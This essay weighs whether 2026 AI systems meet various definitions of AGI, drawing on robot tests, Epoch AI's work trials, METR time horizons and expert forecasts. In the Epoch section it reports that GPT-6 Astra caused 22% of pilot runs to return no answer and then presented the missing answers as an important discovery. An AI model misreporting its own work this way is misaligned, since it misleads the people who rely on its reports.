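The coffee test takes place in a house the robot has never seen, unlike most robot demonstrations. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 network on data from about 104 homes and then tried it in others. Rivière and Denain report that it could put clothes in a laundry basket, put objects away and make a bed, though it often failed on the first try. They also report that it did nearly as well as a network trained in the test homes.

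A later network, π0.6, could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. The robot took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. This would be slow for a laundry business but might suit a household, since the owner could go out while the robot works.

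Success rates are much higher when the job never changes. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help. By contrast, in February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated cooking as still at an early research stage, well short of Marcus's competent cook. They found robots that could grill meat or make a peanut butter sandwich, but none that had made a complete pasta dish or learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

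New tasks are also harder for robots than new homes. In November, LiberAI asked GPT-6 to propose 60 tasks and had its robot try each one ten times, without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. The robot succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at picking up and putting down objects, 34% of attempts at a second group of handling tasks, and 10.5% of attempts at the hardest group, which included long sequences of steps. The average of 36% is impressive for untaught tasks, but most adults could probably do nearly all of them without a demonstration.

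### Language models in control of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the broadest recent test of general-purpose models. Nine of them controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote code to move the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice runs and could keep only its notes and code. It then tried the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

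| Model | Fully successful attempts, out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in its way. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong notes that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

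The practice runs make this a test of learning as well as skill. A person who had never operated a humanoid robot might also fail to do the laundry after only five attempts. Testing human operators with the same code-based controls would show how much of the failure is due to the models.

Longer jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a test released on November 28, 2026, consists of complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, describes two versions. In one, the models controlled floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other, they controlled a simulated robot with a body and two arms, and none of the nine models completed any job.

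The floating grippers remove many of the constraints of a body, such as how far an arm can reach and how its joints bend, so the difference between the two versions suggests that controlling a body is much of the difficulty. Yet even with floating grippers, the best model completed only 5 of the 16 jobs. It did much better on short tasks that began with everything prepared, completing 46 of 80. In a long job, one early mistake can make every later step impossible. A robot that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish a ten-step job only about 35% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes.

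Although robots beat a household robot challenge within months, its designer says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that reliability and safety are still the biggest bottlenecks. Waymo's self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

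## Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definitions

No robot in 2026 could do all the physical work people do, so those who said that year that AGI had arrived must have been using definitions narrower than "any task a human can", and their definitions differed considerably from one another.

### What the claims meant

In February, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models were already AGI if we judge them as we judge other people. According to a reply by Marcus and two co-authors, their evidence included success in the Turing test. A model could pass that test without being able to hold a job or remember what happened last week.

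Jensen Huang of Nvidia first claimed that AGI had been achieved in the spring, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. R&D World calls his standard "modest". To meet it, an AI agent would only have to create an app worth a billion dollars that goes viral for a while and then "kind of dies away". Creating a hit app is a single task, and luck plays a large part in it. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. People built Nvidia, so by Huang's own estimate the agents fell short of humans. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" and gave no definition.

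Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years. It would still be "jagged", meaning far better at some things than others, but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. After Astra's release he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes a more cautious remark, that people may one day date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, because it gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than any person.

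If Brockman still had his spring definition in mind, OpenAI's test results don't establish the claim. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. People would fail some of these tasks too, but a system that scores 41.4% is far from being able to do almost any task. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

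The policy writer Dean Ball had made a similar claim about an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, saying it at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed at the start of 2026. She said the model couldn't do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

The business professor Ethan Mollick made the most carefully limited claim, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He counted an AI as an AGI if it could match most experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers, a definition he noted leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. He judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met it. From a single request, it turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, working out the controls from the code of two existing apps and writing six games.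 He also told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Both results are impressive, but a plan and first issues don't show that the business would earn $20,000 a year.

### What the skeptics replied

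Marcus and his co-authors accuse people who say AGI is here of weakening the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that only recently have people equated it with benchmark scores or economically useful work. But Nilsson's earlier employment test already judged AI by whether it could do the jobs people are paid to do.

Their argument about benchmarks is stronger. Companies have strong financial reasons to train models on questions that resemble the tests, and a model trained this way may do much worse when the situation changes slightly. In medical studies cited in support, models stayed accurate even when researchers removed key information from the question, which suggests that the models weren't using it. The models also became unstable after minor changes.

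Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite two analyses of workplace tasks from 2023 and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. None of these could cover models released in the fall of 2026. Slow adoption would also keep the economic effect small for a while, even if the models could do the work.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, telling Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody did. If he is right, Astra fails the definition of AGI as the ability to do any task a human can, however well it does at mathematics. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubts that anyone can judge whether Astra qualifies as AGI, because no definition is stable enough. But several definitions are clear enough to test separately,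 and a system can meet some without meeting others.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran of the field who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a weak objection under the plain definition, which requires an AGI to do only what humans can do. Joscha Bach, another veteran, told Musser he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do after reading far less, whereas today's models have to take in most of the internet. His standard is like Chollet's. By Blaise Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI arrived years ago. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way for a machine to do an unlimited range of other tasks.

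### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of AGI that researchers have proposed. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that Astra's results cover only some of the abilities people have suggested testing.

The comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Nobody could realistically have run some of the other listed tests in a week, such as the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the robot student test, in which a machine has to earn a university degree.

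The Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check. Under a definition that requires one general system, the discovery can't count as Astra's.

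Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to a list that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. It has ten tasks. Four come from the five that Marcus had suggested earlier: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a long program without bugs, and turning proofs into symbols. The list leaves out the cooking and adds six others:

- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
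- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would regard success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. There is a good case that current models can handle games, given Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and that they can turn proofs into checkable form. The writing tasks look much harder. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing. A system that failed at both the book and the screenplay would have to pass all the others to reach eight.

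A typical adult could probably manage only the film, novel and video game tasks, so a machine that passes fewer than eight may still match an ordinary person. None of the ten tasks needs a body, so passing them all wouldn't be enough to meet the plain definition.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The research group Epoch AI gave models work that its staff do, whereas most benchmarks consist of short questions with answers that a computer can score. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI, but the AI failed at all of them. By October the experiment covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

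In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders scored the models' work against a list of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be earning the easier points. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

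The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at picking up a pattern from examples and at anything that needed judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

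*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch's November tests of newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A difference that large between models with similar benchmark results is a good reason not to judge them by benchmarks alone.

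In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work might not help much. In one partial success, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

Epoch's test is harder on the models than it looks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, models will always seem to fail nearly everything left. The tasks are also set to the standard of a specialist research group, and most adults would fail them too, at least without training.

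The Remote Labor Index gives a broader sample, made up of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web design. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. The newer Fable 5.2 may well do better.

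No single freelancer could do all of these projects either. An architect who can't animate or mix sound might match the professionals on fewer than 15.8% of them. So Fable 5 may already be able to do a wider range of projects than most freelancers, while falling far short of OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at *most* valuable work.

### How long a task models can finish

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR gives each AI agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts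 a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success wasn't 50% on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

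The highest figures METR had published by May 2026 were for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus gives its 50% horizon as about 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as only 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These figures imply that the model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. The odds are 4 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at eight hours and even at sixteen. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on those that take a person about ten minutes. METR hasn't measured reliability that high because it would need many more short tasks.

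The long horizons are also uncertain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who estimated 30 to 40 hours for the models of the fall. Todd extrapolated this from a general index of Anthropic's models and didn't measure it on tasks.

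Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. METR agrees that the chart is limited to software and adds that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and have no exact measure of success. Its human times come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon means tasks that would take a new hire eight hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

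OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. From these data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap exists because experts work faster than METR's newcomers, perhaps ten times as fast, but adjusting for that would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long.

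### Work beyond almost any human

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This proof and the Navier–Stokes proof put the best models ahead of nearly every living mathematician in at least part of the subject.

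AI systems have achieved similar feats in engineering and biology. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop, with its own windows, file storage and network drivers. Mythos 5.2 accurately modeled 28 of 34 protein shells of the kind that can carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic chose both demonstrations, so they are better evidence of what the models can do at their best than of how often they succeed.

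Under the plain definition, a system has to do any task a human can, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make up for failing to design a clear chart. The results do refute one old reason for doubting that AGI was near, the claim that language models could only repeat what people had already worked out.

They also make the failures more puzzling. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with the question "what did the user want me to do". Someone trying to prove a famous conjecture knows exactly what the proof must show, and a computer can check it. But a colleague who asks for something usually leaves much of the goal unstated, and only someone who knows the office can judge the result. This fits the results at Epoch, where models did well on defined tasks and badly on open-ended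 ones.

### Verdicts for three kinds of work

The best models beat a typical adult on most short, well-specified computer tasks, and they often beat professionals. They aren't yet reliable enough to take over whole projects.

There is less evidence about whether AI systems can learn on the job. Astra learned unfamiliar games within minutes, but Cotra wrote in January that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is a small, more recent example of this lag, since a new designer would normally pick up the house style in a few weeks. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a model started a skilled job, took corrections for months and kept what it had learned.

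Models are improving quickly at physical work, but from a low level. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, the set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5.2 completed fewer than half of its attempts in the humanoid test.

In the table, "not shown" means that nobody has demonstrated the ability, though models may still have it. The verdicts use the best current model for each kind of work. This favors AI slightly, because most of the definitions require a single system to do everything.

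| Definition | Met? | Computer-based work | Learning on the job | Physical work | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any task a typical adult can do | No | Nearly | Not shown | No | Nine models got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. |
| Legg and Goertzel: cognitive tasks people can typically do | Not shown | Nearly | Not shown | Not required | Most people can learn a job over months and remember it. |
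| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task humans can do | No | No | Not shown | Not required | Models failed every task in Epoch's November trial. |
| Nilsson: jobs people do for pay | No | No | Not shown | No | Many jobs are manual, and Fable 5 matched professionals on only 15.8% of freelance projects. |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | No | No | Not shown | Unclear whether required | The same 15.8% is far from "most". |
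| Shanahan: able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human | Not shown | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Models have learned short games quickly, but not skilled jobs. |
| ARC Prize: acquiring any skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | In short games only | Not shown | Not shown | Astra beat the human baseline in games that last minutes. |
| Morris and colleagues, level 1 (Emerging) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not required | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023. |
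| Morris and colleagues, level 2 (Competent) | Disputed | Nearly | Not shown | Not required | It depends on whether "most" tasks means short ones or whole projects. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not shown | Nearly | Not shown | Not required | A zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 had, limits the total to 90%. |
| Mollick: most experts' level at most intellectual computer tasks | Almost | Almost | Not required | Not required | Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. |

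## How the definition changes the forecast

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich included "AGI 2027" among his nine predictions for the following year in the annual *State of AI Report*. He grades his predictions every year, but Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade AGI 2027?"), points out that this one doesn't define AGI. Current models already almost meet Mollick's definition, so the prediction is fairly safe under that one. Under Nilsson's, it would mean that machines will be able to do every paid job, including plumbing, within about a year.

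A forecast is worth grading only if someone with no stake in the result could decide whether it came true. That judge has to know what evidence is enough, as well as the tasks, the reference human and the limits on practice and cost. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction gradable. It would count the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of several kinds of work, the minimum being nearly all AI research and development. Employees of AI companies could judge that fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait because companies don't always release their strongest models quickly.

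### Every task or every occupation

The best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in 2023 and published in 2024, shows how much the wording matters. AI Impacts asked when researchers expected *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts also asked about the "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation instead of every task, and the median answer was 2116.

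The second date, 2116, should not be later than the first, 2047. A dentist's job consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next and fitting the other tasks together, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also be better and cheaper dentists. A researcher who was 30 in 2023 would be 54 at the first date and 123 at the second, so the two dates suggest very different career plans.

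*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), explains that full automation requires companies to deploy the machines as well as build them. The need for deployment would justify some delay, but in both questions respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. They probably pictured surgeons and carpenters when they read "occupation", and something shorter and easier to automate when they read "task". If so, the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions more than respondents' beliefs about AI.

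Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is asked can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one such change. A survey can ask how likely a milestone is by a given year, or in which year its probability will reach a given level. Both questions measure the same belief, but the 2023 survey found huge differences between the answers.

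Since the previous survey, a year earlier, the median forecast for HLMI had moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation from 2164 to 2116. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one of its kind. The respondents answered before GPT-5 existed, so neither date is a good guide to what AI researchers think now.

### Replacing "any task" with a checklist

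Giving a judge a short list of tests can make a question less sensitive to wording, but a system may pass the tests without having the ability they stand for. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of GPT-4, which could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning needed to practice law.

The problem gets worse when the tests are public because, as Chollet argued, developers can prepare a system for any task they know about. A system that can do 60% of all human tasks has about a 13% chance of passing four secret tests picked at random, but its developers could train it to pass four tests announced in advance every time.

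The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions of this kind, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and one about the first "general" AI system. The weaker question used to be titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and the table shows its criteria from that time. The criteria for the stronger question come from two copies of it, one on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and one made in March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

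| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pass the tests | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Questions | At least 90% on sentences where common sense determines what a word refers to | An average of at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields |
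| Technical skill | A 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Fourth ability | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play, and exploring all 24 rooms | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |
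| Median forecast in mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Range | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both questions require a single system that can, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress while it works. This requirement excludes a bundle of separate programs, but it doesn't make the lists broad. A system could build the Ferrari and still be unable to load a dishwasher. The robotics test at least doesn't penalize the software for poor hardware, since the system may use whatever motors and grippers suit the job.

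The conversation is the open-ended part of the stronger list. In two hours, judges could teach the system a card game they had just invented and then play it, or ask it to find the mistake in a sketch. Handling everything such judges thought of would show much more than passing three fixed tests. But two hours is short, and the list has no separate test of learning. The "weakly general" question does have one, the Atari game, so the stronger milestone is not simply a harder version of the weaker one.

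Metaculus has also relaxed the stronger list. The older wording required a system to average 90% on the question set and score at least 75% in every field. By March 2026 only the average was required, so a system could fail a field completely and still pass. The median forecast was then September 2032, and by mid-2026 it was almost two years earlier.

The rules for settling the question also matter, because they could let a company in effect judge its own system. The question can be settled by a demonstration, by a vote of its author and two AI experts, or by a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a standard isn't false just because its author profits from it, but is less suitable as a public standard. The same caution applies to whoever declares that a system has met the standard.

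### Professionals at the 90th percentile

A panel can vote on a broad definition instead of checking a list. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting. They had to imagine a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
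- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The milestone arrives when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. This makes clear who decides, although the panelists might take a year or two to agree about a system that already met the conditions. No individual could meet this standard, which is also true of level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues. In a footnote, the Institute sets a different standard by summarizing the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

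The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. Because the experts' median year assumes that AGI arrives this century, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming arrival this century has to reach 62.5%. Experts put this conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation because it combines medians from separate answers.

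The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and its forecasts may have been too cautious even then. Experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model nearly reached that on May 8, before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, though people who were wrong about 18 months of progress aren't necessarily wrong by decades about the 2040s.

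### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier within weeks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave dates for two milestones. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows* quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his date of 2030 for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Taken literally, "every field" includes surgery and carpentry, which would make the second milestone one of the most demanding anyone has dated. If it means only intellectual work, the milestone is close to what the expert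 panel expected around 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts AI research separately from other tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. Mowshowitz himself thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and uses that as its definition of AGI.

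The two milestones are close together because these forecasters expect that an AI able to do AI research would build better AIs, which would then master the remaining fields. Someone who doubts that this would happen quickly could accept their date for the first milestone and put the second one decades later.

Differences in definition can't explain why the AI Futures Project's and the expert panel's forecasts are so far apart. Both forecast AI that outdoes very skilled people at mainly non-physical work, and the AI Futures Project sets the higher bar for how skilled those people are. The panel added conditions about cost, sale and agreement, but these might account for a few years, not twenty. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that definitions cause some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often still reach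 very different conclusions.

Forecasts also depend on the forecasters' methods. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its mathematical model had moved its median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, more than all the new evidence about AI since April had.

### Cotra's replacement for AGI

Ajeya Cotra tries not to use the term AGI because she thinks it invites people to weaken its meaning. In Planned Obsolescence, she warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her own definition counted AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, an admittedly arbitrary threshold.

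She now proposes three thresholds, each based on what would happen if the humans or the AIs disappeared. The numbers in this table are invented, with normal progress set at 100.

| Stage | Progress without the humans | Progress without the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before any threshold | 0 | 60 |
| *Adequacy*: AIs can make some progress alone | 5 | 45 |
| *Parity*: losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans | 50 | 30 |
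| *Supremacy*: the humans only get in the way | 105 | 5 |

Farming hasn't even reached the first stage. Tractors multiply what farmers can grow, but would sit idle without people. Chess is at the last stage, since a human partner can only slow a chess program down.

Cotra gets six milestones by applying the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes making chips, building factories and supplying power. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would probably need far less data to learn a new skill, including how to control robots. The production milestones would then depend mainly on installing enough AI and building enough machines for it to operate.

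These milestones are much clearer than "AGI" because they refer to a specific kind of work and a specific comparison, but some are hard to judge. Cotra admits that nobody would hand over a research program to barely adequate AIs, so AIs could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Parity has a similar problem, since no company would remove all its staff to test for it.

In January, Cotra had proposed a single milestone, a population of AIs that could keep making more copies of themselves and their machines indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. Planned Obsolescence explains that this would involve work such as mining quartz, making chips from it, and repairing the power grid with robots. The AIs would have to be doing this work already, since the ability to do it wouldn't be enough to keep them running. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage because she expects companies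 to automate the work as soon as they can. She thought the milestone might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this milestone may never arrive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agree on the milestone but argue about robots, workers' unwritten knowledge, and whether companies would profit from replacing those workers. A better definition didn't bring their forecasts together, but it made their disagreements easier to see.

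### When a vague goal is enough

In a forum post, Milan complains that people call AGI too poorly specified to be useful and then discuss when it will arrive. This isn't always inconsistent, because a loose definition can be enough for a rough forecast. Someone driving from Munich to "the Baltic coast" knows to head north without choosing a town, and the choice only starts to matter a few hundred kilometers later, when the roads to Kiel and Gdańsk separate.

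Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, and so have forecasts that use different definitions of it. That shift can help a government decide whether to prepare, even if it hasn't settled what AGI means. But a law that took effect "when AGI exists" would need a definition that a court could apply.

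Andrew Conner, Milan's correspondent, doubts that AGI will have an exact arrival date. He compares the question to asking when machines outperformed humans at mechanical work, which has no single answer because machines became far better at digging long ago but still struggle to sew clothes. But he thinks "better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks" describes something real that people should plan for.

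### How each choice moves the date

The forecasts differ in which human they use as the reference and in how they treat physical work and learning. In the table, "not tested separately" means that no condition mentions learning, although a system might need to learn to qualify.

| Forecast | Reference human | Physical work | Learning ability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI (asked in 2023) | Human workers, at every task | Included | Not tested separately | 2047 |
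| Metaculus, "weakly general" | A typical college-educated person | None | One Atari game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general" | At least some humans | One model car | Not tested separately | November 2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professionals | Excluded | Not tested separately | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | Top experts | Excluded | Not tested separately | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
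| Cotra, self-sufficient AI | None | Everything that keeps AI running | Needed for new technology | More likely than not by early 2036 |

The difference between two forecast dates can't be attributed to their definitions alone. The expert panel excluded physical work and still gave a date twenty years later than the Metaculus question, which includes a robotics task. Different people answered, and assembling one model car is a much smaller demand than doing every office job in the economy.

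A fairer comparison uses the same forecaster and changes one choice in the definition at a time. Suppose someone has predicted when an AI will be able to do any office task a typical adult can.

| Change | What the forecast is now about | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
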